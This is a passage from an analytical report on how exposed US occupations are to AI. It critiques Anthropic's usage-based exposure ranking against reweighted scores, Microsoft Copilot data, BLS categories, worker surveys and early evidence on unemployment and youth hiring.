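| Transportation and moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These shares count tasks, not users' jobs, so the table is an imperfect guide to who uses Claude. But computing workers were also heavily overrepresented in Anthropic's survey of Claude users.

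### Reweighting the scores to match the workforce

Yin and Ogut try to remove the distortion by adjusting each occupation's score for how heavily Claude's logs represent it. They start with a ratio:

representation = share of Claude conversations / share of US jobs

For computing as a whole, the ratio in consumer use is 32.3 / 3.4, or about 9.5. For food preparation it is 0.7 / 8.8, or about 0.08. They assume that a score built from logs equals the occupation's true exposure multiplied by this ratio, plus some error. Dividing by the ratio should then recover the true exposure:

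reweighted score = original score / representation

Some error would remain even if the assumption held, because the tasks people bring to Claude may not be typical of their jobs. No available data show how large that error is.

Two hypothetical jobs show what the division does.

| | Share of conversations | Share of jobs | Representation | Original score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
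| Small specialist job | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 60% | 6% |
| Large service job | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 30% | 60% |

The specialist job starts with twice the score of the service job and ends with a tenth of it.

The real results are similar. Yin and Ogut report that customer service representatives rise 145 ranks and office clerks 132, while statistical assistants fall 340. The new top occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Across all occupations, the original and reweighted scores have a correlation of 0.78, so the broad order changes less than the top of the list. Yin and Ogut conclude that the original scores describe exposure among Claude's users, and the reweighted scores describe it in the workforce. In the workforce, they find, exposure falls more on large, middle-skill service and office jobs.

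### How well the correction fits Anthropic's score

The correction assumes that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its share of conversations. Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's measure this way, as the 2023 feasibility ratings weighted by conversation share. But Anthropic counts a task as soon as it has appeared 100 times, and further use doesn't change the score unless it changes the automated share. If people sent Claude twice as many requests for code, programmers would still score 74.5%. Their representation ratio would double, so their reweighted score would halve, making the job look less exposed even though people were using AI more.

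The category figures also show that heavier use does not always mean a higher exposure score in Anthropic's ranking. Arts and media tasks account for about twice as many consumer conversations as sales tasks, even though sales jobs employ six times as many people. Yet observed exposure is 27% for sales and 19% for arts and media. Personal use explains part of the difference, because Anthropic's score leaves it out.

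The reported changes in rank don't fit the published list either. Customer service representatives are second in Anthropic's ranking, so they can't rise 145 places. Yin and Ogut name statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries as the most exposed occupations before the correction, but only programmers are in Anthropic's top ten. According to the note to the chart of these changes, the starting ranks are based on each occupation's share of consumer conversations in February 2026. If the note is right, the changes of 145 and 340 places are differences between a ranking of how much people use Claude for each job's tasks and a quite different ranking, so they don't measure how far the correction would move any occupation on the March list.

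The correction also favors large occupations. If two jobs have the same score and the same number of conversations, but one employs ten times as many people, the larger job's reweighted score is ten times as high. In the extreme case, where the score is only the occupation's share of conversations, the correction cancels that share and leaves only the occupation's share of employment. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this, and say that their main correction avoids it by keeping the ratings of what an LLM can do. Even so, the three occupations that reach the top are among the largest in the country.

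Their policy example has the same weakness to a greater degree. They imagine a $10 billion retraining fund and find that $3.87 billion would go to different occupations if officials divided it by employment instead of Claude use. But dividing it by employment alone would give food preparation about $880 million because it has 8.8% of the jobs, whether or not an LLM can do any of the work. The example shows that Claude conversations are a bad basis for dividing a retraining budget, but not which workers are exposed.

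Reweighting also doesn't change the scores of jobs with zero exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards, because zero divided by any ratio is still zero. Platform selection is most worrying for these jobs, since a product with few users in kitchens provides little evidence about kitchen work.

Much of the dispute is about why some occupations have low use per worker. Cashiers may be missing from the logs because they lack access to Claude or use another product, in which case their score is too low and should be corrected. But if they are missing because they have little reason to use an LLM during a shift, their low score is accurate, and correcting it removes information. Yin and Ogut provide some evidence on this. Occupations with a high representation ratio in Claude use also tend to be those where more workers report using any AI product on the job, with a correlation of 0.39 for consumer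 use and 0.28 for enterprise use. Some of the skew therefore reflects real differences between jobs. The correlations are modest, so selection could still explain much of the skew, but the survey has as few as five respondents in some occupations, which would weaken any correlation.

### Effects on the link with jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory found that more exposed occupations tend to have weaker projected job growth. Yin and Ogut reproduced this result, finding that projected ten-year growth is 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between occupations). With the reweighted scores, the difference is 0.38 points. They attribute 45% of the original association to the mix of occupations in Claude's logs.

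The link has the same direction after reweighting, but the change in its size is uncertain. The 95% margin of error around the original estimate runs from about 0.35 to 1.05 points, which includes the reweighted figure. The scale also differs between the two calculations, because the standard deviation across occupations is 13.3 points for the original scores and 3.3 for the reweighted ones. Projected growth isn't an entirely independent test either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS approach to generative AI’s impact on employment projections*, its staff used earlier exposure scores, including the 2023 ratings, to identify the occupations that AI was most likely to affect.

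Reweighting changes the result more for actual employment. Yin and Ogut use 13.1 million records from 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. They compare how employment changed after 2022 among people in more and less exposed occupations. With Anthropic's scores, each additional standard deviation of exposure is associated with a fall in employment of 0.14 percentage points relative to less exposed occupations. Reweighting reduces this to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

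But an appendix table shows that leaving out 2020 and 2021 reduces the original estimate to 0.003 points, almost zero, even without reweighting. The pandemic hit employment very unevenly across occupations, so those two years may explain the original result at least as well as Claude's user base does.

Yin and Ogut also rebuild the score from consumer conversations alone and from API traffic alone. The consumer versions are associated with falling employment and the API versions with rising employment, although none of the API estimates is clearly different from zero. Companies send different tasks through the API and automate more of them, so Yin and Ogut go too far when they argue that only the users differ because both versions use the same models and classification method. When they use plain conversation shares instead of the rebuilt score, both channels are associated with similar declines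 in employment. Treating a single set of usage data as a fixed property of occupations is still poorly justified, because the choice of channel and measure can change the sign of the result.

### Selection at the usage minimum

The mix of people who use Claude can still distort Anthropic's ranking, mainly by changing which tasks reach 100 uses. At the top of the ranking, much of this skew makes no difference. Correcting software errors accounted for at least 6% of use in November 2025, or about 240,000 uses in a sample of four million. Dividing that by 15, roughly the overrepresentation of computing in enterprise use, would leave 16,000 uses, far above the 100 needed.

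The skew matters much more for tasks near the minimum of 100 uses. Food preparation has about a thirteenth of the consumer conversations that its share of jobs would suggest. If it had its full share, a task with only eight recorded uses would reach 100. Some kitchen jobs that score zero could then get small positive scores, if their tasks also passed the feasibility test. This calculation assumes that the missing workers would use Claude as often as those already in the data. That probably overestimates their use, because early users are probably the people who found Claude most useful.

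Weighting the task counts before checking them against the minimum would suit Anthropic's method better than dividing the finished scores. It would probably lower the scores of some specialized computing jobs, whose rarer tasks may qualify only because so many technical people use Claude. It would also help separate jobs that score zero because few people in them use Claude from those that score zero because an LLM can do almost none of the work. Yin and Ogut do not try this, and outsiders would need the counts for tasks below the minimum to do it.

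The user base also keeps changing. Yin and Ogut divide occupations into four groups by their share of consumer conversations. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 41.8% of occupations changed group, but only 4.4% moved by two groups or more. Movement has slowed, with 14.5% changing group between November 2025 and February 2026 and none moving by more than one. Yin and Ogut link the earlier changes to new products, especially Claude Code, which they argue brought more programmers to Claude.

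Their evidence for that is inconsistent. In the text, computing's share of conversations rises from 28% in the first round to 36% in August 2025. An appendix table gives 37% for the first round, which matches the 37.2% Anthropic published, and shows hardly any increase by August. The groups did change, but the role of Claude Code is less clear than they suggest.

### Microsoft's Copilot ranking

Logs from another company's chatbot are a better test than reweighting Claude's logs, because they come from different users. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) ranks 785 occupations using 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot. Half of the conversations are a random sample, and half are drawn from those that users rated with a thumbs up or down.

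The ranking uses 332 work activities that many occupations share, such as responding to customer inquiries, instead of tasks specific to one job. An AI model matches each conversation to every activity that fits, separately for the person's goal and for Copilot's action. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the goal is to resolve a computer problem and the action is to advise on technology.

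An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Tomlinson and colleagues then calculate:

occupation score = Σ (*importance* × *completion* × *scope*)

The sum covers all of the occupation's activities that count. *Importance* is the activity's weight in the job, *completion* is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the task, and *scope* is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The researchers calculate one score from people's goals and another from Copilot's actions, leaving physical tasks out of the second, then average the two.

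Unlike Anthropic's score, this one gives less credit for failed attempts. It also doesn't use the 2023 ratings to decide what to include, so its correlation of 0.73 with those ratings reflects real agreement rather than the method. But it doesn't exclude personal use.

The table compares some occupations from the top and bottom of both rankings.

| Occupation | Place in Anthropic's ranking | Place in Copilot ranking | Copilot score |
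|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | Outside top ten | 1 | 0.492 |
| Historians | Outside top ten | 2 | 0.462 |
| Writers and authors | Outside top ten | 3 | 0.454 |
| Customer service representatives | 2 | 7 | 0.408 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 5 | 26 | 0.350 |
| Computer user support specialists | 10 | 37 | 0.334 |
| Computer programmers | 1 | Outside top 40 | Below 0.334 |
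| Dishwashers | Joint last | In bottom 40 | 0.018 |

Only three of Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations are in Copilot's top 40. Programmers, data entry keyers and medical records specialists are among the seven missing. The two rankings agree much more closely on broad categories. Computing and sales lead the Copilot ranking, each with an average score of 0.29, followed by office work at 0.26, and all three are among the top four categories in Anthropic's ranking.

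Platform selection probably worked in the other direction for programmers, lowering their place. Many would have taken their coding questions to a specialized tool such as GitHub Copilot, a separate Microsoft-owned product, rather than to a search engine's chatbot. The data also predate Claude Code. Programmers' first place in Anthropic's ranking therefore depends more on which product was studied and when than their high exposure in general does.

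Writers rank much higher than in Anthropic's list, probably because the Copilot ranking includes personal writing and doesn't give less weight to back-and-forth editing.

The high rank of customer service representatives has the strongest support, because they rank high in both Anthropic's ranking and the Copilot ranking. Copilot's data contain no API traffic, so their rank there can't result from Anthropic's rule that all API requests are automated. They would rank only 35th if Tomlinson and colleagues counted which activities appear in the logs and ignored how well Copilot handles them. The agreement between the rankings is also limited as evidence, because a chatbot answering a member of the public is acting much like a customer service representative, whatever the question. Logs from almost any chatbot would therefore probably put this job near the top. In Copilot's data, providing information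 to customers is 8.6 times as common among the chatbot's actions as among people's goals.

Most jobs at the bottom of the Copilot ranking are physical, as in Anthropic's. They include roofers, hotel cleaners, orderlies and logging equipment operators. But only eight occupations have scores that round to zero, compared with 411 in the tally of Anthropic's scores. Tomlinson and colleagues chose their 0.05% minimum partly to avoid zeros, because a ranking is more useful when fewer jobs are tied. The difference in the number of zeros is therefore weak evidence about the jobs themselves.

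Of the six jobs that Anthropic names as having zero exposure, only dishwashers are in Copilot's bottom 40. The group that includes bartenders averages 0.20, slightly more than lawyers and judges at 0.17. The reason is clear from fast-food cooks, who score higher than 83% of occupations when the score is based on people's goals, but higher than only 6% when it is based on Copilot's actions. Copilot can help people prepare food but can't do it for them, and many of the conversations about preparing food were probably with people cooking at home.

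Architecture and engineering jobs also score differently, averaging 0.22, seventh among 22 categories, while their observed exposure in Anthropic's data is only about 4%. Much of this difference may arise because shared activities pool similar work that Anthropic's method divides among many engineering specialties. The result strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's figure for engineers is too low.

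Pay has little to do with exposure in the Copilot ranking. The correlation between an occupation's score and its average wage, weighted by employment, is 0.13, because sales and office jobs employ millions of people on modest pay. This suggests that the 47% pay gap between the two extreme groups in Anthropic's study may not apply to the workers in the middle.

Yin and Ogut compare Anthropic's most exposed quarter of occupations with lists drawn from other data. Of the occupations on either Anthropic's list or the one based on Copilot's scores, 28% are on both. The figure is 19% for the list based on Claude's own consumer conversation shares from February 2026. If the lists are equally long, Anthropic's shares about 44% of its occupations with the Copilot list and 32% with the Claude list, compared with 25% by chance. Copilot's scores therefore match Anthropic's ranking better than Claude's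 conversation shares do, which is further evidence that the ranking doesn't just record what Claude's customers do most.

### The BLS exposure categories

On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter, are in the very high group. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow.

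BLS combined five existing sets of scores. Three are theoretical: the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, an older index that links AI applications to human abilities, and ratings from GPT-3.5. The two observed sets are Anthropic's observed exposure and the Copilot scores. BLS converted each set into percentile ranks, filled in the missing 5% of values, and calculated each occupation's median rank across the theoretical sets and across the observed sets. An algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians.

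The observed part is the median of two numbers, which is the same as their average, so Anthropic's data supply half of it. Anthropic's data also overlap with the theoretical part, because Anthropic's score depends on the 2023 ratings and the GPT-3.5 ratings apply the same framework to the same kind of task list. Only the abilities index and the Copilot scores are largely separate from that framework. If an occupation is near the top of Anthropic's ranking, its presence in the very high group is therefore only partly independent confirmation.

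Percentile ranks also magnify the effect of Anthropic's usage minimum. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines an occupation's rank as the percentage of scores strictly below its own, so every occupation that scores zero ranks at zero. If these occupations make up 54% of the total, as in the online tally, an occupation that scores 1% ranks at 54 or higher. One minor task that reaches 100 uses could therefore raise the observed half of a job's result by at least 27 points. This matters most for jobs near the border between two groups, where a few extra conversations with Claude could change the official label.

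The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that its two observed sources may overrepresent early adopters, and that neither shows whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job. Its categories are also relative, so "very high" means that an occupation is more exposed than most others, not that AI can do most of its work.

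## Surveys: what workers say about AI in these jobs

Surveys can show how many people in an occupation use AI in their job, which usage logs can't. By this measure, among the occupations at the top of Anthropic's list, programmers and marketing analysts use AI far more than most workers, while customer service representatives and data entry keyers use it less than average.

These figures come from Bick and colleagues, who surveyed about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Nearly 14,000 respondents had jobs. Each worker gave a job title, saw up to ten of the most important tasks that O\*NET lists for it, and picked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work also said which of these tasks it regularly helped with.

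An occupation's adoption rate is the share of its workers who say they use generative AI in their job. Across the workforce, the rate rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. The question covers every AI product, so the answers don't depend on who uses Claude. Adoption rates aren't comparable with observed exposure, which concerns tasks rather than workers. But if both measures reflect how much AI is used in a job, they should rank occupations in roughly the same order.

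### Agreement and disagreement at the top

The survey paper's tables include five of Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Information security analysts | 48.6% | 85.4% |

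Programmers, marketing analysts and security analysts are among the ten occupations with the highest adoption rates in the survey. The answers about tasks also make the marketing analysts' score more believable. Among workers who prepare research reports, 60.7% use AI for that task. The figure is 57.5% for analyzing data to find trends and 55.0% for developing marketing plans.

The survey does not support ranking programmers far above software developers. Developers have an adoption rate of 78.8%, almost the same as programmers, but they are outside Anthropic's top ten. The difference in their scores probably comes more from O\*NET's task lists than from how much the two groups use AI. Respondents also choose their own job titles, so some "programmers" may be developers by the official definition.

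The survey results for customer service and data entry conflict with the ranking. About 31% of workers are in occupations with an adoption rate below 30%, so both jobs are in or near the bottom third for adoption. Receptionists and information clerks, who do similar work to customer service representatives, have one of the lowest rates, at 7.6%.

The paper's tables do not include medical records specialists. In the nearest occupation listed, medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8% of workers use AI. Use is also low for two tasks that resemble a records specialist's work. Of the people who prepare health or medical documents, 14.6% use AI to do it, as do 7.9% of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance. Medical records specialists' fourth place in the ranking therefore probably does not reflect widespread chatbot use in records departments.

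Some of these rates may be based on few respondents. Bick and colleagues leave out occupations with fewer than 20 respondents, but a rate of 30% based on 20 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Customer service is a large occupation, so its figure should be much more precise than the one for data entry keyers. The order of occupations is fairly stable between survey waves, with correlations of about 0.8.

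### AI use near the bottom

Fast food and counter workers have an AI adoption rate of 11.3%, the same as maids and housekeeping cleaners. The rate is 13.8% for janitors and 5.3% for animal caretakers. Like the ranking, the survey shows that people in hands-on jobs use AI least, but some of them do use it. Occupations with adoption rates below 10% account for only about 1% of workers, while the ranking's zero-exposure group contains 30%.

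Both results can be true because workers can use AI for something other than their main tasks. None of the respondents who present menus or food information to customers used AI for that, and none who drive trucks used it for driving. But a counter worker who uses ChatGPT to write a message about swapping shifts could still count as an AI user.

The paper's tables have no row for cooks either. The closest figure is for the whole accommodation and food services industry, where *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts adoption at 30.5% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14.6% in mid-2024. That figure includes hotel managers and marketing staff. Even supervisors of food preparation and serving workers are at 26.2%, so the rate for cooks is probably closer to that of fast food workers.

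A few manual jobs have surprisingly high rates, including construction equipment operators (60.7%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%). Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs find uses that exposure scores don't capture. That may be part of the explanation, but small samples in these occupations could also easily mislead. The survey is online, and equipment operators who regularly fill in online surveys may be more comfortable with AI than most of their colleagues. The researchers weight the sample to match the workforce by age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for this difference.

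### Why clerical workers use less AI than predicted

Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's adoption rate using the version of the 2023 feasibility ratings that gives full credit to tasks an LLM could speed up only with extra software. Across occupations, this version has a correlation of 0.70 with adoption, compared with 0.21 for the version that counts only tasks an LLM could speed up by itself. This supports Anthropic's decision to treat both kinds of task as equally eligible for its ranking.

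The predictions fail badly for clerical work.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |

For receptionists, the prediction may be wrong, since much of the job is greeting people at a desk. That can't be the full explanation for customer service or data entry, because the Claude logs show that an LLM can do some of their main tasks.

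Barriers to using AI could explain the gap. Bick and colleagues distinguish workers' own obstacles, such as limited computer skills or little reward for working faster, from obstacles in the task, such as confidential data, compliance rules and fixed procedures. A bank teller, for example, can't paste a customer's account details into a chatbot, even if it would save time. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) also finds that office and administrative staff use AI less than their exposure would suggest, and mentions regulations, workplace norms and workers' own preferences as possible reasons. Its survey of about 25,100 US workers is separate from Bick and colleagues', so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

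Danish evidence suggests that employers strongly influence whether workers use chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support specialists and office clerks. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. Some of this difference may arise because employers invest in chatbots where they are most useful. The figures combine all 11 occupations, so they don't show how much customer support staff in particular would respond to these measures.

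*From Exposure to Adoption* finds that in European workplaces, exposure to AI translates into use more strongly where employees have a say in how their organization runs. This seems to fit customer service representatives and data entry keyers, who often follow set procedures on systems that someone else chose.

The other explanation is that companies automate the work without the worker using a chatbot. The survey asks, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" If a company's website sends customers' questions straight to Claude, its customer service representatives can truthfully answer no. They may also answer no if they use software that drafts replies but don't realize it uses generative AI. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss these embedded uses and treat their rates as a lower bound.

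This explanation fits the results for repair records well. Claude use for recording computer faults and repairs is almost entirely automated, but none of the surveyed workers who record service or repair work used AI for it. Software that writes its own logs would produce this contrast, although many of those workers may also be mechanics who use paper job sheets.

Evidence from companies is more limited. According to 2026 US Census figures reported by TechInformed, firms that use AI most often apply it to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Customer service is not in the top three, which is slight evidence against the idea that automating it is already routine. But these percentages count all firms equally, whatever their size, so a few large companies could automate many customer inquiries with little effect on the figures.

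Both explanations are probably right. Barriers are the better-supported reason why few clerical workers use AI, but they can't explain why the same jobs score so high in Anthropic's ranking, which requires someone to be sending those jobs' tasks to Claude. In customer service, many of those tasks come through the API from companies' own software, and a few companies could send enough of them to produce a high score.

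If barriers are the main cause, adoption should rise as employers provide tools and training. Experience may also help. Among workers who use AI, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than otherwise similar newcomers. If companies are automating the work directly, adoption among customer service representatives could stay low while their exposure keeps growing.

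### Conversations filed under the wrong job

Bick and colleagues raise a general criticism of chat logs that may also help explain the high clerical scores. An O\*NET task usually combines a basic activity with its purpose in a particular job. A classifier reads the conversation but usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it tends to choose a task whose description names only the activity.

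Their example is an economics professor who asks an AI model to help analyze data for a research project. This belongs under the O\*NET task of researching topics in the professor's field. A classifier might instead label it as analyzing data to identify trends, a task O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, an accountant who asks Claude to copy figures from an invoice could add to the score for data entry keyers.

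Bick and colleagues sorted AI use into 332 broad work activities and compared their survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Use was much more concentrated in the logs. The ten largest activities account for 46% of use in Anthropic's data, 53% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's, but only 22% in the survey. Editing written materials accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT messages, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this activity. Most people who edit at work do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract.

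The survey's shares correlate at 0.34 with Anthropic's, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The correlations between the three companies' logs are also weak, from 0.08 to 0.38.

Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect classification, because a share of conversations isn't an adoption rate. In Bick and colleagues' model, the number of conversations about a task is:

conversations = *amount of work* × *adoption rate* × *conversations per use*

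Suppose two tasks are equally common and half the people who do each one use AI for it. If the first takes five conversations each time and the second takes one, the first will have five times the share of the logged conversations.

Bick and colleagues name Massenkoff and McCrory among the researchers who use shares of conversations to measure exposure. In the March ranking, however, the number of conversations doesn't affect a task's score once the task qualifies, so the very low correlations exaggerate the problem for Anthropic's scores. Designing computer systems or applications makes up 16.7% of use in the Claude data and 2.0% in the survey, and this one activity accounts for 61% of the squared disagreement between the two. When Bick and colleagues compare only the order of the activities, the correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.57. Their Anthropic data also date from March 2025, before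 the two weeks of use behind the ranking.

Misclassification still affects the ranking by changing which tasks meet the usage minimum. Requests from people in other jobs can push a task with a generic description over the minimum. A task that describes a specific professional purpose can fall below it because its requests were classified under other tasks.

### The scores most in doubt

The survey evidence raises the most doubt about the low scores for professional and managerial work. Directing an organization's operations accounts for 4.1% of AI use in the survey, the largest share of any task, but only 0.2% in Anthropic's data. AI adoption is 79.7% among chief executives and 78.2% among computer and information systems managers, yet management's observed exposure is low compared with its theoretical exposure of 91%. A third of the people who direct operations say they use AI for that task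 itself. Managers may still use AI mainly for emails and reports, which would make the low score for management tasks partly right.

Architects and engineers are in a similar position, since Hartley and colleagues find high AI adoption in these jobs despite their low observed exposure. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 55.5% of people who develop models of systems, processes or products use AI for that work, twice the predicted rate. Legal work may also score too low, since half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI to do so.

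Among the high scores, those for data entry keyers and medical records specialists look least reliable. Both jobs consist largely of activities, such as copying and checking information, that people in many other occupations also do. The scores may still be relevant to the future of these jobs. If accountants can use Claude to extract figures from invoices themselves, their employer may need fewer data entry keyers, even if no keyer uses AI.

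An occupation's score is a poor guide to whether any one person in it uses AI. Bick and colleagues find that occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI. The task a worker is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and also accounting for who the worker is raises that to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain very little of the difference between workers.

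### How much of their work Claude users think AI can do

Anthropic has compared its scores with workers' own judgments, using its survey of Claude users. Respondents estimated the share of their work tasks that AI could do alone by choosing one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands for each occupation and calls the result reported exposure.

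Occupations with higher observed or theoretical exposure also tend to have higher reported exposure, so Claude users broadly agree with the ranking about which jobs AI can do more of. The level of exposure they report is above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure.

The wording of the question may explain much of that. It is about what AI could do, while observed exposure depends on what people have used Claude for, so reported exposure should be higher. The test for theoretical exposure is whether AI could halve the time a task takes, which is easier than doing the task with no human help. Also, even the "almost none" band has a midpoint above zero, so reported exposure has to exceed observed exposure in any occupation where observed exposure is zero.

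Anthropic gives two other reasons for the gap between survey responses and observed exposure: not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks, and the survey mostly reaches people who use AI a lot. Anthropic also draws the broader conclusion that respondents use AI for more than its scores reflect, but a question about capability isn't enough to support that.

People in the same occupation can also give different answers. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. Many of them said that AI lacks judgment and doesn't understand context. People who hand more of their tasks to Claude give higher estimates, either because they have seen what it can do or because they already believed it was capable.

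Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The expected increase was about the same in jobs with high and low exposure, so Claude users don't expect the gap between the top-ranked jobs and the rest to widen over the next year.

The sample limits how far these results apply. Anthropic invited a random selection of Claude users, but those who replied may differ from those who didn't. It also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, mid-May to early June. Managers, like computing workers, are heavily overrepresented, at 23% of respondents compared with 7% of US workers. Only 12% of respondents are women, though women are overrepresented among the most exposed workers in the March study. The survey is therefore better evidence about programmers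 than about customer service representatives or data entry keyers, and it provides little evidence about cooks. To protect privacy, Anthropic also combined occupations that had few respondents with others of similar exposure. This averages out individual differences and can make the measures look more closely related than they are.

### Expectations of job loss

Workers in exposed jobs are slightly more worried than others. Hartley and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 21% in occupations with higher theoretical exposure, and 16% in those with lower exposure.

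The two surveys differ on whether people who use AI more are more worried about their jobs. Hartley and colleagues find that each additional ten hours of AI use a week is associated with a 3.2-point increase in the expected chance of losing one's job, even among people in the same broad occupation. In Anthropic's survey, people who hand more work over to Claude are more optimistic about AI's effect on their job security. Time spent using AI is not the same as willingness to delegate to it, and people who expect AI to threaten their job may be less willing to hand it whole tasks.

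How worried people are about AI also seems to depend on what they use it for. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, the more worried half of AI users were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. Nearly half of the less worried group used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more worried group. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI to help with drafts see it as an aid, while those who watch it do a central part of their job learn that it could replace them.

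## Jobs, hiring and pay at the two ends of the ranking

So far, unemployment has not clearly risen more among the most exposed workers than among those at the bottom of the ranking. The signs of harm are in hiring, especially of people in their early twenties, and in customer service, where employment is falling. Official projections are weaker for several jobs near the top of the ranking, but there are many exceptions.

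### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory made unemployment their main test because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. A drop in job advertisements is harder to interpret, since a related occupation may be hiring more. They took unemployment rates from the CPS, starting in 2016, and compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the zero-exposure group. Their measure is the change in the gap between the two groups since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

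effect = average gap after the release − average gap before it

Suppose the exposed group's unemployment rate went from 3% to 4% and the other group's from 5% to 5.5%. The gap between them would have gone from −2 points to −1.5, so the measured effect would be half a point. A recession that raised both rates equally would not change the result. In the real data, unemployment rose slightly more among exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

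This method assumes that unemployment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which isn't always true. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in the zero-exposure group, whose jobs are more likely to be in person. A slump in restaurants today could raise unemployment among cooks and hide a rise among office workers in the comparison.

The test can also miss effects smaller than about one percentage point, by Massenkoff and McCrory's estimate. It would easily detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", which would double the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. But the group is a quarter of US workers, or more than 40 million people, so one point is over 400,000 people. The test is therefore good evidence against a general collapse of office employment, but it could miss the loss of every job in the occupations ranked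 first and third, computer programmers and data entry keyers. If all of them became unemployed, the group's rate would rise by only about 0.6 points, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics job counts.

Average exposure may also not be the right thing to compare. Massenkoff and McCrory cite the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who argue that if a job's value depends on every task going well, employment may not change until AI reaches all of the job's tasks. They also cite Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentration of the exposure in a few tasks can offset this. If either argument is right, two occupations with the same score could fare differently.

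Finally, the official unemployment count includes only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out those who give up the search or go back to college. Many graduates looking for their first job have no previous occupation, so the survey can't assign them to either group. The unemployment gap could therefore stay the same even if young people found it much harder to enter exposed occupations.

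### Hiring of young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, which follows the same people from month to month, to count how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job and whether it was in an exposed occupation. The rate for jobs with zero exposure stayed at about 2% a month. The rate for the most exposed jobs began to diverge in 2024 and fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release is 14% below the 2022 level, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such fall. Anthropic's chart of these rates had its labels reversed, giving the opposite impression, until the company corrected it on March 8.

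Massenkoff and McCrory point out that when hiring into exposed jobs slows, young people may be staying in their current jobs, taking different ones or returning to school rather than becoming unemployed. The unemployment rate of young workers in exposed occupations has stayed flat. Surveys also tend to measure job changes less accurately than employment, since a person who describes the same job differently in two months can look like a new hire.

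The result would deserve little weight on its own, but payroll records had already shown a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. The November 2025 version of the paper covers millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms, up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. Young software developers and customer service representatives were among those whose employment fell.

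The paper's best-known figure, a relative decline of 16%, compares young workers in the most and least exposed occupations after allowing for whatever was happening at each firm. For example, if a company cut all its hiring because interest rates rose, that would not count as an effect of AI. The paper's introduction gives the decline as 15 log points, which is about 14%, so the exact size is a little uncertain.

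Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations. The decline remains when they leave out technology firms or jobs that people can do remotely. It appears in occupations with many college graduates and in those with few, so disrupted schooling during the pandemic is unlikely to be the main cause. Their exposure measure did not predict what happened to young workers in earlier years, including the first months of the pandemic.

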